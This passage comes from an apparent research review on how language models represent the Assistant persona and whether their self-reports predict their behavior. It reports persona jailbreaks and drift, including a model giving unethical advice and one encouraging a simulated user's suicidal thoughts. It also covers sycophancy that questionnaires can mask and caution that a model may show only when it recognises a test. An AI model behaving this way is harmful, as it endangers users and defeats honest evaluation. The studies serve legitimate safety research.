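Most of a model's movement along the axis follows the user's latest message rather than building up slowly, as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Much of what looks like drift may therefore be a response to changes in the user's messages. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. A run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant's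 range, and it then refused half the time when the user asked about obtaining a fake passport.

However, models can also drift during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in multi-step coding sessions, some far longer than 15 turns. Some models drifted substantially from the Assistant's usual manner, a few almost immediately, while one hardly changed. Compacting the earlier context did not reliably reverse the drift. The study measured behavior, so it doesn't show whether the models moved along the axis itself.

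#### What limiting the movement does

Steering adds the same push everywhere, even to a model that is already behaving as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues devised a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 10 and the projection is 7, capping adds 3v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at about the Assistant's typical value and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one long conversation, Llama without capping encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model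 recognised the thoughts as signs of serious distress.

Capping keeps a model near the Assistant but doesn't determine everything about the character it plays. Angels and demons lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Across roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with later harmful responses (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). *Social Priors* (2026) found a clearer limit to capping in versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned different expectations about the social world. All of them had moved away from the Assistant, the antisocial version furthest. After capping, they still agreed almost completely with the claims they had learned.

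### Recognising one's own text

A model could represent the Assistant without connecting that character to its own output. In self-recognition tests, researchers check for this connection by asking a model which texts it wrote.

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the chat model could often tell its own writing from human writing. When shown one text at a time, it scored between 52 and 66 percent on four collections, where guessing would give 50. The pretrained version scored at chance.

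The researchers then computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation for human texts from the mean for the model's own texts, using pairs the model had judged correctly. Steering with this vector at the right layer made the model claim or deny authorship essentially every time, whoever had written the text. Removing the vector reduced how often the model claimed authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, but did not affect unrelated yes-or-no tasks. The researchers also added the vector only to the activations for the text being judged, and not at the point where the model answers. This "coloring" made the model more likely to treat the text as its own, even when it had to choose between two texts.

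The pretrained model had information about whether it had written a text but did not use it to answer. Its activations also projected further along the vector for texts it had written than for other texts, but the projection was unrelated to its answers, and removing the vector had no effect. In the chat model, the projection weakly predicted the answers (correlations of about 0.11 to 0.14).

"Written in the style of a chatbot" would describe this vector about as well as "written by me". The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. Once the researchers made all texts the same length, the model could barely distinguish its own writing from that of other chat models.

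#### Twenty-two writers and twenty-three judges

If a model's self is mainly the Assistant, changing the character should change what it claims. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested this in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged the summaries under the same personas and as the unmodified Assistant. Each score has a simple definition:

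claim(g, e) = P(the model playing e answers "Me" about a text by g)

On average, personas claimed their own summaries with a probability of 0.78. As the Assistant, the model claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. G. also measured the distance between each persona's average activations and the Assistant's before the model was asked about authorship. The Assistant was less likely to claim a persona's summaries as this distance grew. The correlation was −0.88, so distance accounts for about 77 percent of the variation in the Assistant's claims.

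Among the more distinctive characters, the judgments were lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. Distance between the two characters can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. A comparison with the Assistant did better:

advantage(g, e) = H_Assistant(text by g) − H_e(text by g)

The advantage is large when the judging persona can predict a text much more confidently than the Assistant can. For example, a pirate's advantage over the Assistant on a dragon's text may be larger than a dragon's advantage over the Assistant on a pirate's text. To check whether the Assistant was special as a reference point, G. replaced it with each of the 22 other personas. The Assistant was among the best three of the 23 reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but it was a poor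 reference point for judges close to it, such as the professor.

All of this is correlational. A pirate's dialect could both put the pirate far from the Assistant in activation space and make the Assistant deny writing the pirate's summaries, without the model measuring any distance. The study covers one model and one kind of text. G. speculates that the model compares "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this" because the Assistant is the one alternative always available to it.

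An earlier experiment on the same model, with the Assistant as the judge, provides some causal evidence. Steering along an entropy direction moved the Assistant's claims of authorship from 5 to 99 percent, for both human and self-written summaries. The effect was strong when G. steered only the text before the summary, but steering only the summary never made the model claim a human's work. This looks more like a general readiness to answer "Me" than recognition of a particular text. The Assistant also claimed the pretrained model's summaries about as confidently as its own, so it may be judging something closer to "I could have written this."

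#### Recognition without a report

A model can also process its own text differently without being asked who wrote it. G. and Lindsey gave five large chat models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of each model's predictions as it read. For every model, entropy was lowest on its own text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear at around 70 billion, and the pretrained Llama didn't show it.

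The effect persisted when all five models played pirates, so recognising the Assistant does not fully explain it. Within Llama, though, entropy was lower when the reading persona matched the writing persona, and lowest when both were the Assistant. The self in question seems to involve both the weights and the character.

The researchers then tested whether Llama could explicitly report interference with its answer. They asked it to think of a food, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model could often say that someone had supplied the opening. Next they replaced its stored activations for the user's question with those for a request to describe haggis. The supplied opening now matched what the model had apparently intended, and the model mostly stopped reporting interference, even when they made the change after the answer was complete.

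This report did not depend on the entropy and surprise signals. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along those directions, the model's report stayed the same, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. So Llama has one internal signal that tracks its own text and affects how it continues, and another that it uses when asked about interference. Six of Li and colleagues' models likewise had a readable signal for their own messages but failed to recognise them. In both cases the model doesn't use the signal when it answers, and there is no sign that it is concealing anything.

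The separation may not hold for every question about authorship, since steering along an entropy direction changed the claims in G.'s experiment. But it still shows that a model can contain information about itself that it fails to report.

### Reading self-knowledge from action

Animal researchers can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it skip trials and record which ones it skips. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each difficult question or passing it to a teammate. The model first sees 50 questions with the teammate's results. If it has a usable signal of its own uncertainty, it should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman identifies those questions with a separate test.

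A model could also pass on questions simply because they look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures the relation between two quantities after accounting for others, such as a question's topic and length. For some models, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This helps to separate a model's prediction that it would get a question wrong from its prediction that people would, as the condition about the speaker requires.

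A small effect remained. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. Using the entropy of the model's earlier answer instead of its correctness raised the correlation to nearly 0.5 for the best model. General signs of difficulty often predicted the decision at least as well, but models responded to many of them in the wrong way. For example, several passed on questions with numerical answers, although their accuracy on those was above average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, and this happened on only two question sets. Newer models generally did better, but the study included none released after August 2025.

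A model that delegates poorly may still have a signal of its own uncertainty. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often instead of delegating, and this habit may have hidden what they could detect.

A second test measures whether a model can anticipate what it would say. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer, which it can't see, was wrong and asks for a different one. Some answers would change anyway, so he compared the results with those from a prompt saying that the answer had been lost in transmission. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often under the "wrong" prompt, and random guessing, implausible choices or added noise couldn't explain the increase on either question set. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

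In these games, researchers infer an internal signal from choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed the signal directly. They first measured GPT-4o's confidence on questions it had to answer. When they later allowed it to abstain, that confidence predicted its choices about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor they tested. In Gemma 3 27B they then built a direction by the usual subtraction, from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, ranked by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. On 500 other questions, the abstention rate was 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence. The push towards high confidence made the model answer more often but did not improve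 its accuracy, which fell slightly, from 59.2 to 53.7 percent of the questions it answered.

This is strong evidence of use, but the margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction partly encodes the decision it is meant to explain. The earlier measurement in GPT-4o avoids that problem because abstaining was not yet an option, but it is only correlational. Together, the two results are good evidence that models use something like confidence in their own answers. Such confidence is a very narrow self-representation, since it concerns one answer to one question rather than the model's character.

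Models that reason in writing before they act need a further check, because they can read their own words. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) added one sentence to the end of identical stretches of reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or its negation. Across nine open models, the rate of calling a tool for help was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher with the negated sentence than with the confident one. The changes had little to do with what the models could solve alone. Only 42 percent were in the right direction, about 2 points more than chance. So when a reasoning model delegates a question, it may be acting on a sentence it has just written, whether or not that sentence reflects how likely the model is to be right.

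## Behavioral disposition: how a model reliably acts

Researchers can measure how a model acts without asking it about itself or reading its activations. They choose an action, such as taking the riskier of two options, and a range of situations. For each situation s in that range they estimate

P(action | s)

which is the probability that the model takes the action in that situation. The full list of these probabilities is the model's behavioral disposition towards the action. Such a probability is hard to estimate for a person, who remembers the previous attempt. A researcher can put a model in exactly the same situation a thousand times, each in a new session, and count.

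### Why an average is not enough

It is tempting to reduce the list to one number:

average = Σ w(s) P(action | s)

The weights w(s) add up to 1 and set how much each situation counts. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each of two models takes the risky option, as a percentage of trials.

| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a card game for points | 40 | 90 |
| Advising a user on a non-refundable booking | 40 | 60 |
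| Choosing an untested software package | 40 | 8 |
| Deleting a user's files without a backup | 40 | 2 |
| Average with equal weights | 40 | 40 |

The two models have the same average, but only Model A would regularly destroy files. The average also depends on how often each situation appears in the test. If card games made up 70 percent of the test and the other three situations 10 percent each, Model A would still score 40 and Model B would score 70, although neither model had changed.

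Model B is easier to predict than Model A, even though it looks inconsistent. If we knew both lists and always predicted the more likely choice, we would be right 85 percent of the time about Model B and 60 percent about Model A.

### What a thing would do

A disposition concerns what an object would do, and an object can have one without ever showing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model that has never had access to a file system may already be disposed to delete files carelessly.

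The simplest analysis is that an object has a disposition if it would act in the relevant way under the relevant conditions, but philosophers have found counterexamples. A glass in protective packing is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if struck. A dead electrical wire might be attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it doesn't have the disposition to do so while it is dead.

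Both cases have counterparts in language models. Software that blocks a model's deletion commands protects the files without making the model more careful. If a model becomes cautious because it recognises a safety test, the test creates the caution it was supposed to measure.

The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck. This account allows dispositions to come in degrees, and it is close to the list of probabilities above. Its main difficulty is that there is no agreed way to weight the cases. Anyone who averages a model's behavior has the same problem when choosing the weights w(s).

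Some philosophers also explain beliefs as dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that believing there is beer in the fridge means matching a stereotype well enough. The stereotype is a cluster of dispositions, such as saying there is beer when a guest asks, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, and feeling surprised to find none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. He treats personality traits similarly. Being hot-tempered means getting angry at minor provocations, cooling off slowly, and so on.

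People can match only part of a stereotype. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses someone who sincerely affirms that all races are intellectually equal but often reacts as if they weren't. He concludes that the person judges that the races are equal, but that their dispositional belief is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. One could describe the card player from the start of this report in the same way. We expect a cautious agent both to say "I am cautious" and to stop after a few cards. If the model does only the first, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it is cautious.

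Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include conscious experiences, and it is unclear whether language models have any. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his account of belief altogether. The definition of a behavioral disposition doesn't depend on this dispute, because it covers only what a model does.

For the same reason, a behavioral disposition doesn't require self-representation. Salt dissolves in water without representing itself as soluble. In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel imagines a being made of solid balsa wood that always acts exactly like a person with a certain belief. It would have the behavioral dispositions that go with the belief, though philosophers disagree about whether it would have the belief itself. Likewise, the card player could be reckless out of habit, without representing itself as a gambler.

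### What psychologists learned about traits

Psychologists have long argued over how well a few broad traits can summarise a person's behavior. The modern debate began with Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 repeatedly found between questionnaire traits and behavior measured in other ways (Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). At that level, a trait accounted for at most 9 percent of the variation in behavior.

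Funder thinks critics exaggerated the importance of this. Later work raised the upper limit to about 0.40, and correlations of this size are enough to get a two-way prediction right 65 to 70 percent of the time. They are also comparable to the effects of situations in some famous studies, and traits predict important life outcomes.

Traits do better when researchers average over many situations. If behavior in any two situations has a correlation of r, the averages over two separate sets of k situations have a correlation of

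kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 25, the result is 0.86. The review *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* accordingly concludes that both sides were right, because traits weakly predict behavior at a given moment but predict long-run trends very well.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that averaging a person's behavior across situations discards important information about how it varies between them. They draw on a study of children at a six-week summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child responded to five situations, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The researchers then expressed each child's behavior relative to what was typical in that situation. If only traits and noise remained after this adjustment, a child's pattern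 of highs and lows in one sample of situations would not predict the pattern in another, and the average correlation between the two would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance and 0.19 for prosocial talk.

Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the camp data, shows two children who were similarly aggressive overall but in different situations, much like Models A and B. One child was much more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less so than average when another child made a friendly approach. The other child was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches.

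Mischel and Shoda call these if-then patterns signatures of personality. Funder points out that they are less stable than average levels of behavior. In one analysis of adults, the averages had a stability of about 0.80 and the signatures about 0.30, a figure critics had once cited as evidence against traits.

Signatures may also be related to how people see themselves. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if-then patterns were more stable, with a correlation of nearly 0.5, while the others' patterns had almost no stability. A self-description that looks false when compared with average behavior may therefore reflect a real pattern.

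*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that many moral benchmarks are built on the assumption that language models have stable values, although experiments on people suggest that even pleasant smells or lawnmower noise can change how helpful someone is.

### From questionnaire items to advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, measured something very close to P(action | s) in 25 models. They started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 they could reword as advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that other people do so. From these they generated 2,262 scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against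 it. Each model answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and another model classified which action each answer recommended. Ten people also judged which action was preferable.

In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human judges preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Even some of the strongest models recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 percent of the scenarios where at least eight judges agreed, and small models often did little better than chance.

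When people were evenly divided, a typical model still gave the same recommendation in over 90 percent of its 20 answers. If such a model recommends the impulsive action half the time overall, it must do so nearly always in some scenarios and almost never in others, as Model B does.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models how strongly they agreed with the reworded statements. They compared these self-ratings with the models' recommendations, using only scenarios on which people disagreed so that an obviously right answer would not decide the result. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended impulsive actions more than half the time.

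That contrast is less clear than it looks because a score of 4 on a seven-point scale is not equivalent to a 50 percent rate of impulsive advice, and the rate depends on how tempting the scenarios are. Comparing how the models rank on each measure gives better evidence because it doesn't require a common scale. The rankings often failed to match too, as models that rated themselves as more impulsive did not reliably give more impulsive advice.

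The scenarios also measure what models advise, and a model that tells a user to book a trip might not spend the user's money on one itself. The researchers told the models to commit to one option, so the results don't show how often the models would have hedged without that instruction.

### The gap between knowing and deciding

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the model makes the decision itself. In one, the model is buying a plain but perfectly functional cup for 99 points and must say how many extra points it would pay for an artistic version. It then explains its choice, and GPT-5.4 scores the decision and explanation together from 1 to 5, in this case for aesthetic sensitivity. The researchers first tried the tasks on people and kept 11 for which behavior correlated with the matching questionnaire score. They also adjusted the behavioral scores to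 fit the distribution of people's questionnaire scores.

For each of the Big Five personality traits, let K be the questionnaire score and D the score from decisions. The benchmark's measure is

gap = (1/5) Σ (K − D)²

averaged over three runs. People had a gap of 0.445. Eleven of the 14 models had larger ones, up to 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5. GLM-5 rated its neuroticism at 1.08, but its decisions scored 3.39. Because the formula squares differences, this one trait accounts for about three fifths of GLM-5's total gap.

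A small gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its decisions can mean very little. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of only 0.189 because both its answers and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale.

The gap also depends on what is in the model's context. Yang and colleagues normally gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate sessions. When they gave seven models both in the same session, the mean gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419. The earlier answers may have influenced the decisions or made the purpose of the test obvious. In another experiment, prompting models to state their traits, relate them to the situation and plan a consistent action reduced the mean gap by 21 percent. A self-description in the context can apparently influence a model's decisions, but these results don't show that a model would use one unprompted.

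The benchmark's main weakness is that it has only two or three tasks for each trait. Even in people, tasks correlated with the matching questionnaire scores at only 0.21 to 0.54, so a person would often show a mismatch on so few tasks too. Such a mismatch also reveals little about how the model's behavior varies between situations.

### Behavior in four roles

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, question whether human personality traits are the right categories for models. For 20 behavioral patterns, they report how often a model chooses each of two opposing ways of acting, and they don't combine these rates into human personality factors. They still took the patterns from human questionnaires, which they used to decide which situations to cover.

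They wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two reasonable options. In one, six bags of groceries are on the kitchen floor, and the options are to put everything in its place or take things out as needed. The scenarios put the model in four roles: choosing for itself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task, and doing the task.

Within a role, a model's profile was highly reproducible, with an average correlation of 0.93 between profiles from two halves of the scenarios. Between roles, the average correlation was 0.76, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97 across individual models. For a typical pattern, the rate at which a model chose a given option differed by 23 percentage points between the roles where it was highest and lowest. A model's advice is therefore an imperfect guide to what it would do itself, which limits what one can conclude from Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios.

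High correlations between profiles don't necessarily show that each model has a distinctive character. If every model avoids cheating and likes tidy kitchens, any model's profile will be reproducible for that reason alone. The camp researchers dealt with this by comparing each child's behavior with the typical behavior in each situation.

The profiles differed from the models' questionnaire scores by 22.7 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported more strongly than they showed. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the opposite for impulsiveness in general. The two studies used different models and scenarios, and models don't seem to have a single bias that one could subtract from their self-reports.

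Liu and colleagues then looked for directions in activation space that control these choices, which they call behavioral mode axes. They built each axis by the usual subtraction, using pairs of written rationales for the two ways of acting. Across seven models, steering toward the riskier or less controlled option raised how often a model chose it from 21 percent to 83 percent, and steering away lowered it to 10 percent. Axes built from first-person choices also worked when the model was giving advice or doing a task.

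When the researchers built the axes from final answers instead of rationales, the same choice could come with a different stated motive. Llama 3.1 8B left the groceries in their bags with either kind of axis. Its explanation with the rationale axis was that this felt flexible and spontaneous, while its explanation with the answer axis was that it wasn't in the mood to unpack. The two kinds of axis were only weakly aligned, so identical behavior can accompany quite different internal activity, which can't be detected from a record of choices alone.

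### Long tasks and rare actions

All three studies use short text exchanges. Even when the models in Liu and colleagues' study "do" a task, they choose between two ways of handling it, and their choice doesn't change any file or bank account. An agent that works for hours with real tools reads the results of its own actions and may meet situations no scenario writer anticipated.

Taubenfeld and colleagues expect dispositions to persist in more complex interactions, citing Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis. But Lu and colleagues also saw drift in emotional conversations, and *ContextEcho* found it in long coding sessions, which gives reason to doubt that expectation.

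Short tests also miss rare actions. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of doing something destructive at each step of a task. A researcher who samples 20 responses has a 98 percent chance of never seeing it. If the steps are independent, an agent that takes 500 of them has a 39 percent chance of doing it at least once. The researcher would need about 3,000 single-step samples, all from situations that carry this risk, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

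## Whether self-descriptions predict behavior

If models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior, a developer could ask a model whether it gambles or gives in to users. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, while measuring a disposition properly can take thousands of trials. Han and colleagues used standard tools from human psychology to test whether models' answers predict their behavior.

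### Steady answers, unrelated behavior

Each model answered two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control and goal-directed behavior. Each model completed 27 runs, three for each combination of three ordinary system prompts and three temperatures.

They first compared six small pretrained models with versions of the same models that had been trained further. The trained versions described themselves more favorably, scoring about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their answers were also 40 percent less variable for the Big Five and 45 percent less variable for self-regulation. The traits were correlated much as they are in people, so that self-regulation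 rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism. These questionnaire results alone could reasonably suggest that training had given the models a personality.

Twelve trained models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, then took behavioral tests. Besides the card game, they took a sycophancy test, in which the model answered a moral dilemma, read a user's conflicting opinion and answered again. A test of implicit bias asked the model to match words such as "good" and "bad" with social groups. One measure of honesty compared the model's confidence with its accuracy, and another compared its first statement of confidence with a later one. For most pairs of trait and task, the expected direction of the relationship came from research on people. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

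About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those pointed in the expected direction, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The first of these figures is higher than the roughly 5 percent of links that should have passed the usual threshold if the answers had nothing to do with behavior. The answers may therefore carry some information about behavior, although repeated runs of one model are not independent, which can inflate such a count. But nobody could use that information by reading the questionnaire in the ordinary way, because a "more self-controlled" answer was about as likely to go with more of a behavior as with less. Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, matching the direction seen in humans 82 percent of the time.

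Han and colleagues also gave the models persona prompts, and then tried to work out from a model's score whether it had received one. Their logistic regression has the form

log [P(persona) / (1 − P(persona))] = β × score + other terms

with the score in standard deviations. For an agreeable persona and self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so each extra standard deviation multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. For sycophancy, which agreeableness predicts in people, β was 0.03, and the odds hardly changed. The researchers tried three ways of writing the persona. One did produce a significant link with sycophancy, but β never exceeded 0.32. A self-regulated persona had no significant link with card play under any of the three.

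### Were these the wrong questions?

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, as the debate that Mischel started showed, so a model that failed such a test might be no less coherent than a person. Human trait words may not describe how models differ, since personality tests don't measure, for example, how often people add disclaimers. Even a well-chosen trait may be too general to predict behavior in a single card game. Two papers from June 2026 each addressed one of these two problems.

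*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) replaced the vocabulary used to describe humans with 240 questionnaire statements about habits that researchers have documented in language models, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with users too readily. One statement reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The 25 models, from 17 developers, rated every statement 30 times, each time in a new session.

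Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. A hundred of the statements formed five groups:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: originality, confidence and willingness to give opinions.
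- Verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help.

The scores were reliable. On every factor, scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher.

To measure behavior, Contreras sent each of the 25 models 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

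| Factor | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People's ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | +0.18 | +0.53 | +0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.63 |
| Boldness | +0.10 | −0.11 | +0.55 |
| Verbosity | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.53 |
| Mean | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.51 |

Noisy ratings lower any correlation, so a weak result could be the raters' fault. The highest correlation one can expect to observe between two measures is

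r(max) = √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of ratings)

For guardedness, the two reliabilities were 0.94 and 0.62, so the correlation could have been as high as about 0.76, but it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

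Verbosity did better, with a correlation of 0.40, about 71 percent of the maximum possible given the noise. With so few models, though, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to +0.70. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words (a correlation of +0.12), but they made somewhat more unrequested offers of help (+0.35).

Contreras suggests that training emphasizes caution more than elaboration, so models call themselves careful regardless of how they act. This is a guess, because nobody varied the training to test it.

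Models' self-reports of responsiveness agreed much more closely with the AI judges' ratings than with people's ratings. The agreement with the AI judges remained after controlling for length and formatting. The difference between AI judges and people was barely significant, in a test that didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, a developer who checked these self-reports against another model's ratings would wrongly conclude that the self-reports were valid.

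The study rules out a moderate average correlation between self-report and human ratings, but 25 models and 20 requests are too few to establish whether the two correlate on any single factor. Contreras estimates that confirming the verbosity result would take about 50 models. The self-reports also depended on the form of the question. Contreras had written multiple-choice scenarios on the same themes as the statements, and the models' ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the statements (a correlation of −0.07). So the gap between self-report and human ratings may partly reflect the difference between filling in a form and chatting, whatever the form asks about.

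### Asking about the task itself

Contreras's statements covered the right behaviors, but as general habits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models about the specific act being measured. This study is separate from Kocielnik's steering experiments. It uses the theory of planned behavior from social psychology, which holds that the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform it, and that intention depends on attitude to the act, social pressure and sense of control. A model rates how strongly it intends to turn cards over carefully in a particular game, rather than rating itself as "someone who is cautious". In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

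The researchers gave 11 models the card game and the tests of sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They wrote two policies for each task. In the card game, one policy was to avoid losses and the other was to seek gains. In the sycophancy test, one was to keep one's own judgment and the other was to defer when unsure. The model rated statements about one policy and then did the task in the same session. The researchers did not tell it to act consistently with its ratings. The 27 combinations of settings and two policies gave about 54 pairs of report and behavior per model for each task.

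Kocielnik and colleagues computed the correlations within each model and then averaged them, to test whether a model follows a policy more closely when it endorses that policy more strongly. Contreras had asked whether models that call themselves guarded are more guarded than other models, and the answers to the two questions could differ.

Within a session, the models' self-reports about specific acts had an average correlation of +0.40 with their behavior across the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks. People's intentions predict their behavior about as well. When the same models filled in the Big Five Inventory before the same tasks, the most predictive trait for each task had a correlation of only +0.06 or +0.07. Asking about the specific act made self-reports much more predictive, as it had for Blandfort's models.

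### A common cause, or words still in view

A model's self-reports and its behavior within a session could agree for two reasons. One is a common cause, where something that training has fixed in the model shapes both its answers and its actions. The answers then predict the actions without causing them. The other is priming, where the questionnaire and the model's answers are still in its context when it acts and influence what it does. In that case, the answers predict the behavior because they help cause it, and the prediction should fail once that text is removed from the context.

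Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, so the model's questionnaire answers were no longer in its context during the task. Both sessions used the same model, temperature, random seed and system prompt. The last two columns of the table give the correlations between the two versions of the experiment, for the reports and for the behavior.

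| Task | Report and behavior, same session | Report and behavior, separate sessions | Consistency of reports | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

#### Sycophancy

The models gave fairly similar reports about sycophancy in both versions, so their behavior must have changed. They practically never gave way to the other person's opinion after rating statements about independent judgment, but they gave way 43 percent of the time after rating statements about deferring and 55 percent of the time with no questionnaire in view. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed almost completely. A safety test that asked these models about independent judgment and then checked their behavior in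 the same chat would have missed most of their sycophancy.

The Big Five Inventory contains nothing about deferring to users in a moral dilemma, but after answering it, the models deferred 17 percent of the time instead of 55 percent. They also turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. The researchers suggest that answering questions about traits and values brings those subjects into the context, where they affect what the models do next.

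They conclude that sycophantic behavior depends on context and does not reflect a disposition. The evidence seems to me to support a narrower conclusion. Their consistency figure compares a session that contains a questionnaire with one that doesn't, so behavior might still be perfectly consistent across two sessions without a questionnaire. A model could have a steady tendency to give way, describe that tendency wrongly, and suppress it for a while after answering questions about independence.

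#### Honesty

Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, but few of the models had correlations near the average of +0.53. In separate sessions, the correlation was +0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.95 for Qwen3 235B and +0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but +0.15 or lower for seven other models.

Even a correlation of +0.97 does not show that small changes in the model's report track small changes in its behavior. The two policies were to adjust one's confidence to the evidence and to keep it stable, and the results form two separate clusters, one for each policy. With data of that shape, the correlation can be close to +1 just because the model's behavior fits its preferred policy better than the other.

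Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the surviving link to differences between models, though they call honesty a provisional case. This explanation fits poorly with their own figures, because they calculated the +0.53 within models, and the coefficient between models was about zero in separate sessions.

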